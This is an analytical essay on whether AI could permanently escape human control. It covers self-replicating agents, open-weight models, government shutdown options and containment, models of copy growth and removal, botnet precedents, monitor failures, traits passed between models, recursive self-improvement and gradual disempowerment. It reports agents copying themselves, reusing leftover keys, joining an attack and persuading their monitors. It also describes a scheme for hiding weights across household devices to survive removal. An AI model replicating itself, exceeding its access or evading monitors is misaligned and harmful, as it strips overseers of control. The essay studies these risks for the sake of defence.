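Real agents do not reach these levels in order. The Qwen models in the Palisade experiments copied themselves, a third-level skill, without earning any money. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, has had money but not that kind of independence. Most projects like it are fragile because they rely on a single source of income, usually novelty cryptocurrencies.

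Even the fourth level falls short of a permanent loss of control. Persistence here means that no single actor can easily shut the agent down, so several companies or governments acting together might still be able to.

### Is it inevitable?

Ball argues that self-sovereign agents are inevitable and probably coming soon. The abilities they need are either commercially useful or hard to avoid when making models more intelligent. An agent with a long-term goal, conscious or not, may find it rational to protect its money, computing power and copies, because losing them would make the goal harder to achieve. Companies might train their own models not to do this, but nobody can impose that training on every developer, and some people want to release such agents on purpose.

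The last point is the most persuasive, because it doesn't depend on any model wanting to escape. It has to happen only once. But Ball also believes that today's frontier systems may already have the necessary abilities. The evidence is against him on this, mainly on whether they can earn money and survive attempts to remove them.

Qu and colleagues claim, more modestly, that self-sovereign agents are a "near-term possibility", and they answer several reasons for thinking such agents will not appear. They argue that an agent could earn enough by being profitable in a narrow line of work, or only some of the time. They also argue that central control by cloud companies and governments affects how common such agents are but cannot rule them out. These arguments show that the obstacles may not hold forever, but not that anyone will overcome them.

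The claim that self-sovereign agents are "inevitable" is also hard to refute without a date. If the chance of one appearing were 5% each year, it would reach 64% over 20 years. That calculation assumes the yearly chance stays the same, but governments might reduce it by restricting the chips such agents need or the development of more capable models.

The word is reasonably accurate for the narrow claim that someone will probably launch an agent that earns enough to cover its own costs for a while, if models keep improving and stay widely available. It is not accurate for the claim that such agents will be numerous, since Ball describes a possible future in which operating independently is unprofitable and few agents do it. It also does not follow that people could never remove them, because that depends on how the agents spread and how hard people search.

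### Open-weight models need no escape

An open-weight model already meets the first requirement, because anyone can download the weights, run them on hardware of their choice and tell the model to keep itself running. The developer cannot shut down these copies, and security around its data centre does nothing to prevent them. In some of the Palisade runs, agents that were supposed to copy the weights from the starting machine downloaded them from Hugging Face instead.

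The remaining protection is that open models trail the best closed ones. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute used outside data to estimate the lag at four months on a broad index of test scores and eight months on METR's time horizons. The longer figure is probably the better guide here, because continuing to run outside a developer's control is a long task. If the lag has not changed, the best open models of December 2026 are about as capable as the best closed models were between April and August. They would then be at least as capable as the agents METR assessed in early 2026, which it judged able to start a rogue deployment but not to defend one.

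Critics of open release argue that it removes the chance to correct a mistake. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that one person releasing a capable agent without safeguards would be enough to cause a loss of control. It concedes that early attempts such as ChaosGPT, an agent whose user told it to cause harm, achieved nothing. But a model that seems to pose no replication risk at release may pose one later, because users can cheaply strip out its safety training and improve it. Air and colleagues did not train their models to replicate, and they think doing so could raise the success rates.

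The UK AI Security Institute lists innovation, competition, independent scrutiny and more diverse oversight among the benefits of open models. Ball adds that if self-sovereign agents are coming anyway, a ban on open models will not prevent them, and people may need more open models to defend themselves.

Ball underestimates the value of delay. Even if such agents are certain to appear eventually, defenders could use a few extra months to repair weak systems and set up identity checks. The institute calls this an adaptation buffer. But Ball is right that a ban in one country would not bind developers elsewhere, and the strongest open-weight models in the Palisade tests came from China's Alibaba.

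The case against release is weak for today's open models, which have not been shown to support themselves or survive a determined search. It is much stronger for a model that could do both. But a developer would have to recognise such a model before releasing it, by testing whether it can earn an income and survive attempts to remove it, as well as whether it can copy itself.

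## Could a model that had spread be removed?

Suppose a model that could support itself escaped and copies of it were running on machines in several countries. People could try to switch them off. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that this works well for a model on known machines, but they point out that it rests on three assumptions: people spot the danger in time, they can reach the machines it is on, and they can interrupt it without creating a greater hazard.

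At OpenAI in July 2026, the second and third assumptions held, but the first failed for weeks. A model that had spread would break the second as well. Air and colleagues write that there is "no single off switch" once an agent starts replicating beyond its original machines. Whether the third assumption held would depend on what else shutting down the machines would stop, including services that people had come to rely on.

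Sienicki and Sienicki leave open the possibility that a distributed system could still be controlled. Companies already run services across many data centres and countries, and coordinated shutdown procedures can reach all of them. Automatic limits can also take effect at the first warning sign, before anyone understands the problem. But somebody has to prepare the shutdown procedures in advance for every organisation whose machines might be involved.

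### RAND's emergency options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and without prior preparation. Vermeer, who works at the American research organisation RAND, assumed an extreme case in which an AI had spread around the world, or was about to, and threatened an imminent catastrophe.

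The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would explode nuclear warheads in space, and the pulse from each explosion would induce high voltages in wires on the ground. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse puts about 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy the small components connected to it.

Much of that strength would not reach the chips. A building with metal siding and no windows cuts the field to a tenth, and Vermeer thinks the materials used for large computing facilities may give them good protection. Each explosion would deliver more than 75% of peak strength to only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

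The pulses would most reliably damage power grids, which people would need to respond to the AI and to stay alive. The attack would look like a first strike to other nuclear states, and they might retaliate. Vermeer adds that it would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people, and an AI that could restore itself from backups might be hurt less. He considers it unlikely that all the necessary conditions could be met. If responders knew which data centres mattered, they could cut the power to those instead.

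### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would aim to stop the AI from copying itself further and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do this.

The first attacks routing, the process by which networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest carriers withdrew those announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The United States would need to control most of these carriers at the same time, and many of them are foreign. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might reverse it automatically.

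The second attacks the domain name system, which turns names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. That makes it the easier target. But other servers keep local copies of the root file, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. The AI could also use numerical addresses directly, since names exist mainly for people's convenience.

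The third option is to disconnect cables. There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Traffic is concentrated enough that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. Satellites and private cables would carry some of the rest. A thorough disconnection would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

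Any of these would interrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and industrial control systems, and the harm would grow with each day of the shutdown. A copy that had to earn money online to rent its servers would also lose that income. But copies on machines that still had power would keep running, and people would have to find them without the internet to coordinate the search.

### Software against software

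Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto any machine they could get into and use up its processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI.

The vermin would take processing power from the machines' other users as well as from the rogue AI, and people might be unable to remove them afterwards. A built-in kill switch would help, but the rogue AI might find it and use it. Similarly, restrictions that kept a hunter/killer AI under human control might make it too weak to beat an unrestricted rogue AI, but without them its makers would be releasing a second AI that nobody could be sure of stopping. The makers could give the hunter/killer AI whole data centres, which would be a large advantage over a rogue AI that had to scavenge for chips.

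Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other two options, though nobody has built them. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and put prevention first.

That conclusion is narrow. Vermeer left out local measures, such as isolating networks or cutting power to particular data centres, and anything that needed lengthy negotiation with other countries. He also assumed an opponent far more capable than any known system. His study is good evidence that one country could not improvise a worldwide removal, but much weaker evidence on whether many countries, acting together with time to prepare, could remove a model that was still struggling to pay for its chips.

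### Containing it first

A planned response would proceed in stages. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adapts the sequence that computer security teams use:

1. Detection: somebody notices the incident.
2. Verification: responders confirm what is happening.
3. Containment: they cut off what the AI needs in order to operate.
4. Threat neutralisation: they remove the AI or make it unable to return.
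5. Recovery: they repair the damage, including the damage done by their own measures.

"Containment" here means stopping an AI already at large, whereas elsewhere it has meant the barriers that keep a model in. Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. He proposes three classes of measures for responders. Class 0 affects at most one data centre. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for instance by shutting down regions of a cloud service. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which would probably harm billions of people through the loss of water, food and medical care. He would reserve each class for incidents at least roughly as damaging as the measure itself.

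His framework also distinguishes accidents from AI that resists control. For an accident, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, he proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading in a stock market crash. Responders could reset these quickly, because the trouble stops when the systems are separated. Against an AI that resists, responders would escalate gradually and keep each measure in place until they had confirmed the threat was gone.

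Containment may be enough to begin recovery, because a contained AI can do no further large-scale harm. Responders can start restoring hospitals and banks before they find every copy, but they have to find them all before they lift the containment. Gruetzemacher argues that if they reconnect the networks too early, they return to roughly where they started, and the surviving AI may have learned from its first failure.

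Gruetzemacher gives an example of how a copy might survive. Before its capture, an AI splits its weights among ordinary household devices and leaves a small program that monitors the news. When the news suggests that the emergency is over, the program reassembles the AI. Storage would be easy, since a one-terabyte model spread over 10,000 devices would take up only 100 megabytes on each. Running the model across those devices would be extremely slow, as he acknowledges, so the program would do better to move the weights to rented chips. Nobody has reported an AI doing any of this.

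The only sure methods Gruetzemacher offers are to leave some of the containment in place indefinitely or to replace the affected computers and networks altogether. Neither is attractive, but both matter for whether a loss of control would be permanent, because people who cannot prove that the last copy is gone may still be able to stop it from running. With containment, they would have to keep it in place for as long as they were unsure. His framework does not cover detection or verification, and detection was the stage that worked worst in 2026.

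### A toy model of growth and removal

How fast would responders have to work to keep removals ahead of new copies? Let N be the number of running copies, g the rate at which they make new ones and r the rate at which people remove them:

dN/dt = (g − r)N

Suppose that copies would double every 10 days if left alone, which makes g about 0.069 a day.

**Illustration with invented figures**

| Removed per day | What happens to the number of copies | Days to get from 100 copies to 1 | Days to get from 800 copies to 1 |
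|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 10 days | Never | Never |
| 5% | Doubles in about 36 days | Never | Never |
| 6.9% | Stays the same | Never | Never |
| 10% | Halves in 22 to 23 days | 150 | 218 |
| 20% | Halves in about 5 days | 35 | 51 |

A team that removes 5% of the copies every day is losing, though it may feel that it is making progress. To break even, responders have to remove half of any batch of copies in the time the population would take to double without removals. Mandiant's median of 10 days for detecting an intrusion would be only just fast enough to hold this population steady, even if each copy stopped as soon as someone detected it.

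How quickly responders would have to remove copies depends on the doubling time, which is a guess. Making one copy took less than an hour in the experiments by Air and colleagues, but a real model would spend much longer looking for suitable machines. If the number of copies doubled every day, responders would need to remove half of them within a day of their appearing to stop the number from growing.

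If copies double every 10 days, a 30-day delay in detection leaves responders with eight times as many to remove. If they remove 10% a day while the copies keep spreading at the same rate, the delay adds 68 days to the clean-up. In this simple calculation, delay lengthens the clean-up and increases the damage, but it doesn't affect whether the clean-up eventually succeeds.

### What the toy model leaves out

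Delay can decide the outcome if copies help one another. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, start from the same balance of growth and loss and let the agents cooperate:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

Here τ is the average length of an attempt to add agents, p(N) is the chance that N agents working together succeed, κ is the number of agents that a success adds for each existing one, and μ is the share of agents lost during an attempt. The population grows only if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. If agents work alone, their chance of success is the same however many there are, so their number doesn't affect whether the population grows. If larger groups hack better than smaller ones, there is a critical size below which the population dies out and above which it grows, even though no individual agent has improved. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

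An example with invented numbers shows how sharp the boundary could be. Suppose each success adds two agents for every existing one, and a fifth of the agents disappear during each attempt. The chance of success then has to exceed 10% for the population to grow. Suppose also that a single agent succeeds 2% of the time and that larger groups succeed more often, with diminishing returns, following p(N) = 1 − 0.98 × N^(−0.02), which has the form that Crawley and Tanaka derive. The tipping point is then about 71 agents. A group of 50 would succeed 9.4% of the time and shrink, while a group of 100 would succeed 10.6% of the time and grow.

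If something like this holds, a month's delay could be enough for a population to cross the line. Such a line would also help the responders, because once they had pushed the number below it, the remaining agents would tend to die out without anyone having to find each one. Crawley and Tanaka offer their theory as a framework and do not claim that it predicts real populations. They also assume that suitable machines never run short and that a large population is no easier to notice than a small one. Relaxing these assumptions would probably favour the responders.

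The toy model also treats all copies as equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 90 of 100 copies are careless and people remove 20% of those a day, while the other 10 hide well, pass on their methods to their own copies, and lose only 2% a day. The total falls to about 33 within three weeks, which looks like success, but by then most of the survivors are copies that hide well. In less than seven weeks the total is back above 100. Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez similarly warn in *Is AI becoming feral?* that a hurried fix might move bad behaviour to places where it is harder to see. They recommend measures that people can monitor and reverse.

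A rogue population can also grow when its members turn other agents rogue. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adapts the mathematics of epidemics to agents that turn rogue because of material passed on by other agents, while their weights stay the same. The outbreak can spread widely if each rogue session turns more than one other session rogue on average. Responders would have to quarantine or reset the affected sessions, which is much easier than deleting weights from a stranger's computer. They would also have to clear the shared files that carried the material, or a new agent could pick it up again, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July with keys that earlier agents had left behind.

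### What happened to long-lived botnets

Botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, are the closest thing to a precedent. Crawley and Tanaka cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over internet infrastructure through persistent botnets.

The Conficker worm appeared in late 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Security companies and internet registries worked together to block the web addresses it was meant to contact for instructions. This largely prevented its creators from using the network of infected computers, but the worm stayed on many neglected machines for years. In Gruetzemacher's terms, the defenders achieved containment but did not complete the removal.

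Emotet was a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malicious software. Police from several countries seized its servers in January 2021 and used them to send infected computers an update that deleted it. The deletion went well, but Emotet was back by November because people with the code and the skills to rebuild it were still at large.

We can't calculate a success rate from these two cases, but they suggest that defenders can make a botnet useless more easily than they can remove every trace of it. Crawley and Tanaka borrow a related distinction from botnet researchers, between a machine that is only infected and one that is connected to the organisation running the botnet.

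A runaway model would be easier to spot than a botnet program, because of the chips it needs, but harder to disable. Defenders beat Conficker and Emotet by taking control of the channels through which people sent orders to infected computers, and copies of a model that made their own decisions would not need orders. The copies could also rebuild after a raid, as Emotet's operators did. The comparison is most encouraging for large models, which can run in relatively few places, and becomes less encouraging as smaller models become more capable.

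### Defenders will have AI too

The analysis so far has considered human responders working without AI, but they would have it too. Their AI could search records faster than people, repair weak systems before an attacker reached them, and work as fast as the copies it was trying to remove. In the toy model, better searches raise r and better-protected machines lower g.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls defence against other AI the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He wants such models to secure infrastructure, protect people against rogue agents in real time, and invent new kinds of protection. He also thinks there is only a short time in which to use the best available models to tighten the security of critical systems.

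Defenders could use their machines openly, consult official records and get help from the police. If the model that had spread were a copy of a known one, its developer would have identical weights and could study how the model hides and how to detect it. These advantages would give defenders a good chance of removing a model no more capable than their own.

The main objection is that the defending AI might share the fault that made the other one escape control. Pachocki's wording allows for this objection, since he asks for AI that is "powerful, aligned", and he writes in the same essay that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. More generally, Sienicki and Sienicki write that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they depend on the same things. According to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, failures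 can also cluster among agents that share a model version.

A shared fault can weaken a group of monitors more than people expect. As an invented example, suppose three AI monitors each miss a rogue agent 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. If half of each monitor's misses come from a fault that all three share, they all miss it about once in 20. Adding a fourth monitor with the same fault would hardly help.

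There is some evidence of shared weaknesses. More than 90% of the agents active on the message board in July quickly joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the AI models that METR used to analyse the records often found the rogue agents' reasoning persuasive. Neither case involved an AI told to hunt another, and a model with only that task might be harder to persuade. But both cases are a reason to doubt that a second copy of a model is an independent check on the first.

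Using models from different companies would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the companies train their models by similar methods, and all of them have reported agents that cheat or exceed their instructions. Older and weaker models, or ordinary programs that follow fixed rules, are less likely to share the fault but also less likely to keep up.

Defensive AI is probably most dependable when it is used before any escape. People can check a repaired program or a new access rule before they rely on it, and it keeps working even if the AI that proposed it later proves untrustworthy. Gruetzemacher favours protections that rest on physical and mathematical limits, such as power stations with a manual shutdown that no hacker can override. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that defences able to stop a superintelligence at the point of harm would also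 stop people who misuse one.

Developers who released a model to hunt down an escaped one would have to trust it while it worked on machines they might not be able to inspect. Pachocki's argument therefore supports using today's models for security much more clearly than it supports hurrying to build smarter ones. A smarter model would strengthen the defenders only if its developer kept control of it, and otherwise they would face a more capable escaped model. Pachocki also says that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

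## Can control be lost for good without any escape?

People could also lose control of AI that never left its data centre, in ways that guarding its weights would not prevent. If a model helped train later models, the later ones might take on aims that nobody intended. Institutions might come to rely on AI so heavily that switching it off would do more harm than they could accept. And if AI could run the power stations, chip factories and repair work it depends on, people could no longer stop it by refusing to do that work.

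### How a model could pass on its aims

AI already takes part in training AI. Pachocki writes that when developers train a model to follow a written set of principles, another AI usually scores its actions. Models also write most of Anthropic's new code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Suppose a grader slightly prefers agents that finish a job over agents that stop to ask permission. The next model learns to press on when it should stop. If the developer then uses that model as the grader, it may favor pressing on even more, and the fault grows with each generation. This can happen without any model planning it or being aware of it. A model with its own aims could also do it deliberately, by rewarding answers that suited those aims.

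Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then filtered the lists and used them to train another copy of the original model, which named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. When they repeated this with a model that had learned to give harmful answers, the model trained on its numbers began giving some too. The trait did not pass reliably when the two models had started from different original models.

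That last result limits the danger, because a developer that trains a new generation from scratch starts from different weights. Updates to an existing model are more exposed. The experiment also tested only one handover, of traits the researchers had put there themselves. Although it is good evidence that the mechanism exists, it is weak evidence that an unintended aim would survive several generations of frontier models.

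Developers could start such a chain in good faith, because their methods for aligning models are unreliable. Pachocki describes two methods. The first rewards good behaviour during training, but it works only as far as the model generalises from the situations it has met. In July, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people while breaking other rules. The second builds on good behaviour the model has already absorbed from its training data. Enough further training on very hard goals can undo this, because the model learns to distort well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

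Inheritance could also work in people's favour, since a well-aligned model that was good at safety research might help build a better-aligned successor. AI companies are counting on this. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Cotra recorded in October 2025, said that none of them had committed to using a particular share of AI labour this way. Anthropic has since reported that in one week of July 2026, safety work accounted for about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and about 12% of the computing power it used for AI-driven research. It has not published a commitment.

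An AI that does safety research could also weaken control without breaking any rule, for example by leaving out an inconvenient experiment or reporting that a weak monitor works well enough. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's monitors checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. They also flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of those. The system is meant to catch slow-building problems as well as immediate threats, but a skewed choice of experiment can look like ordinary scientific judgement.

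### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above by then, and none was at AL5.

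Anthropic built this index from its own records, including messages on the workplace chat app Slack, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the research goes. If AI leads a quarter of the tasks and people are still the bottleneck in the rest, progress may hardly speed up. The Next Web reported in June that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

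OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI refers to effort, some of which may produce nothing useful. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

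Both companies measured themselves, and outsiders have found fault with similar evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was low. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

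A model could also pass on its aims well before then. It needs to influence only one important part of training, such as the grading, even if people do everything else.

### Would the process feed itself?

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. On 28 September, 22 researchers warned about it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, according to a summary by GovAI, a research organisation. Because developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more. Years of progress might then take months or less.

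The Greek technology site InfoCom reported that Chan and colleagues list AI permanently escaping human control among the dangers. They acknowledge that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent the acceleration of AI development.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong the feedback would have to be. They ask when acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stayed the same. In simplified notation, their condition is

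r × e × c > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| r | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, divided by growth in research effort | About 1, since both roughly triple each year |
| e | Proportional gain in research effort from one more point of capability | About 0.09 |
| c | Points of capability gained when algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.7-fold | About 6.5 |

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. If r is 1 and c is 6.5, e must exceed about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

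The 9% estimate comes from comparing two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had little measurable benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers more recently reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. The gain would have had to be about ninefold to reach the threshold.

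At 9%, a one-point improvement leads to further gains of about 0.6 points, then 0.3, then 0.2. These further gains shrink toward zero and total about 1.4 points. Above the threshold, each round of gains would be larger than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening. They think the engineers very likely overstated their gains, which makes the conclusion safer. But the 9% figure is an average since early 2025, and the latest models may be adding more. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

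METR estimated in November that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. That doesn't settle whether progress is sustaining itself, because companies have also been adding researchers and chips, which could account for the speedup.

Faster progress would make inherited aims harder to control, because more generations would pass between careful human checks. Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of picking up a serious unintended aim that routine tests miss. With two generations between checks, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%, and with 12 generations it is about 46%. (The 5% is invented.)

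### Going back to an older model

If the newest model has a serious fault, its developer can switch it off and return to an older one. A stored model's weights do not change, so the developer could use the old model to train a different successor. As long as people have a model they can trust and are willing to use it, an aim passed from one model to the next does not mean control is lost for good.

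Deleting every old model would make it impossible to regain control by going back to one, but companies can easily avoid that by keeping copies offline. The archive that EleutherAI wants for auditing old models would also keep them available for this purpose.

It would be harder to know how far back to go. The tests that missed the fault in the newest model may also have missed it in the previous two. A much older model is safer because it was too weak to sustain a long deception, whatever its aims, but it is also less useful.

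A developer that restored an older model's weights might still be using training code that newer models wrote, data they chose and monitors they built. Any of these could bring the fault back, much as leftover keys let OpenAI's agents back in on 19 July. The developer would have to check all this material or rebuild it without the suspect models.

Faster progress would also mean giving up more to return to an earlier model. At an ordinary pace, going back to a model from a year ago means losing a year of progress. If automated research had fitted ten years of progress into that year, the developer would lose ten years' worth while its competitors kept theirs. The developer might also need the newer model to defend against similar models elsewhere. In that case, going back would still be possible, but perhaps nobody would be willing to do it.

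### When institutions cannot do without AI

Governments, banks and hospitals face a similar choice once AI has taken over work that their staff used to do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control this way without any sudden takeover. The argument runs as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make it and pass it on.
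2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in each of these roles, and competition pushes organisations to use it.
3. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. Governments that live on oil revenue, for example, often depend less on their citizens' consent.
4. The changes reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can lobby governments that no longer need their taxes, and AI-made media can help both persuade the public.
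5. People who want to reverse the change have to work through institutions that have stopped responding to them.

This argument does not depend on any AI deceiving people or wanting power. Aguirre (2025) likewise writes of superhuman AI in *Keep the Future Human* that "we will grant power to it, or it will take it".

One objection is that an economy exists to sell things to people. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines an exception, in which one company uses robots to mine steel and another uses the steel to make the robots. The two could trade indefinitely, whether or not any person wanted steel. The essay notes that the first companies had to sell to people, and it leaves open whether a whole economy could form such a loop. The thought experiment shows that an economy without human customers is conceivable, but it isn't evidence that the present economy is becoming one.

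Critics also object that if AI systems do what people ask, people can ask them for help in keeping control. An AI adviser that understood the danger could warn a government long before the government came to depend on AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making individual AI systems obedient is not enough, because the systems work for companies and governments whose interests may no longer match the public's. Their reply holds only if people also fail to act together, and good AI advice might make it easier for them to cooperate.

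The argument that control could be lost for good is weakest at its last step. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the process into three stages, in which people transfer authority to AI, become less able to influence events, and lose any realistic means of restoring that ability. Only the third stage makes the disempowerment permanent, and delegation alone does not bring it about, because people who delegate may keep the right to overrule the AI, an alternative to it, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

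These means of recovery still exist. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their companies over the past three years. They also report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. OpenAI, which relies on agents more than almost any other organisation, was still able to pause work on its most advanced models in September.

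People could lose these means through neglect. Kahn reports that several teams at OpenAI have stopped holding the sessions where staff helped researchers with technical problems, because agents now do much of that work. Restarting the sessions would be easy this year, but after 15 years the people who knew the answers might have retired without training anyone. In the same way, a hospital that wanted to switch off a harmful AI might have no staff left who could run the hospital without it, and patients would die during the change. The managers would still have the authority to switch the AI off, but they would probably keep it running.

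Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect growing dependence on AI, but their argument that it would be irreversible is weaker. That argument depends on how long the change takes and on whether institutions continue to practise doing their work without AI.

### Why AI still needs people

AI needs people to generate its electricity, repair its machines and make its chips, so people have some power over it even if they also rely on it. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed watching for the point at which AI's dependence on people would end. A self-sufficient population of AI systems could survive and keep growing without any people. It would run the mines, factories and power stations it needed, and build the robots to work in them.

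Cotra thinks AI could cause human extinction only once it can keep running without people, since an AI that killed everyone before then would soon stop working. The same reasoning suggests that people have not permanently lost control while AI still needs them, because they could in principle refuse to help.

Refusing to supply electricity would stop a data centre once its backup generators ran out of fuel, probably within days. Refusing to make new chips would take years to work, because existing ones would keep running. If, for illustration, 10% of chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still be running after about six and a half years. Either refusal would also deprive people of something, since they use the same power stations and many of the same chips.

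### How far off are the robots?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra debates the question with Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI.

| Question | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI be self-sufficient? | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years; most likely around 50; perhaps never |
| What holds humanoid robots back? | Probably their intelligence more than their bodies | Poor hands and balance, high energy use, frequent repairs |
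| Could AI learn skills that nobody has written down? | Yes, through training and trial and error | Perhaps, but rebuilding the chip industry from textbooks might take decades |

Cotra estimated that manufacturers were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, and no robots wore out, there would be about 5 million after nine years and 100 million after a little over 13. Cotra thinks a sizeable AI civilisation would need millions of bodies. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots.

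The number of robots therefore explains only a few years of their disagreement. Most of it depends on whether today's robots count as the start of the trend. Lee doubts that they do, because a robot that breaks down after a week costs too much for anyone to order in large numbers. He points to the delivery company Starship, whose sidewalk robots worked well six years earlier but are still not everywhere. This is good evidence that companies adopt robots slowly under ordinary conditions, but AI that was far better at engineering might change those conditions.

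AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that the supply of workers, which nobody could manufacture, has always limited production, and that automating mental work would remove this limit. Cotra also suggests that very capable AI might bypass humanoid robots by inventing small, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee thinks this could take decades of new science. Neither can point to a working example, so this possibility mostly adds uncertainty and provides little evidence.

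### AI could find people to help it

An AI that could get enough people to work for it would not have to replace them. Pachocki expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to find ways of "bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing" people. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI no smarter than people could come to outnumber them and control more resources, which would give it plenty to bargain with.

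Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to track the number, because once it fell to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing helpers could be enough to keep it running. Lee agrees that an AI could direct willing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks it would need far more than a few thousand people. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, for example, somebody has to be there to do the work a robot can't.

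Lee's point suggests that an AI would find it harder to rely on a small conspiracy, but it doesn't show that people would refuse to help. Most people who keep data centres running do it because it is their job. A miner in Chile may not know where the metal goes, and would lose wages by stopping work while others kept the mine open. People could use their power over AI only if enough of them recognised the danger and acted together, or if governments acted for them.

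Self-sufficiency is therefore better understood as the latest point at which people could lose their power over AI. They could become unable to use that power much earlier, through bribery, fear or disagreement. But while AI still needs people, such a loss might not be permanent, since workers can change their minds and governments can be replaced. Once AI could maintain itself, it could keep running even if everyone stopped working for it.

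### Which losses would people notice?

An AI becoming physically self-sufficient would probably give the most warning, because mines, power stations and millions of robots are hard to hide. Researchers could also measure how many human jobs remain in each part of the supply chain. An AI that relied on paid or threatened helpers would be harder to spot, because their work might look like any other job.

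Growing dependence would also be visible, but there might be no particular day when anyone raised the alarm, because each decision to replace a team with AI could be sensible by itself. Institutions could measure their dependence by switching off their AI for a day and recording which services failed. A bank that could keep its services running without AI in 2027 but not in 2029 would have a warning that staff numbers alone might not provide.

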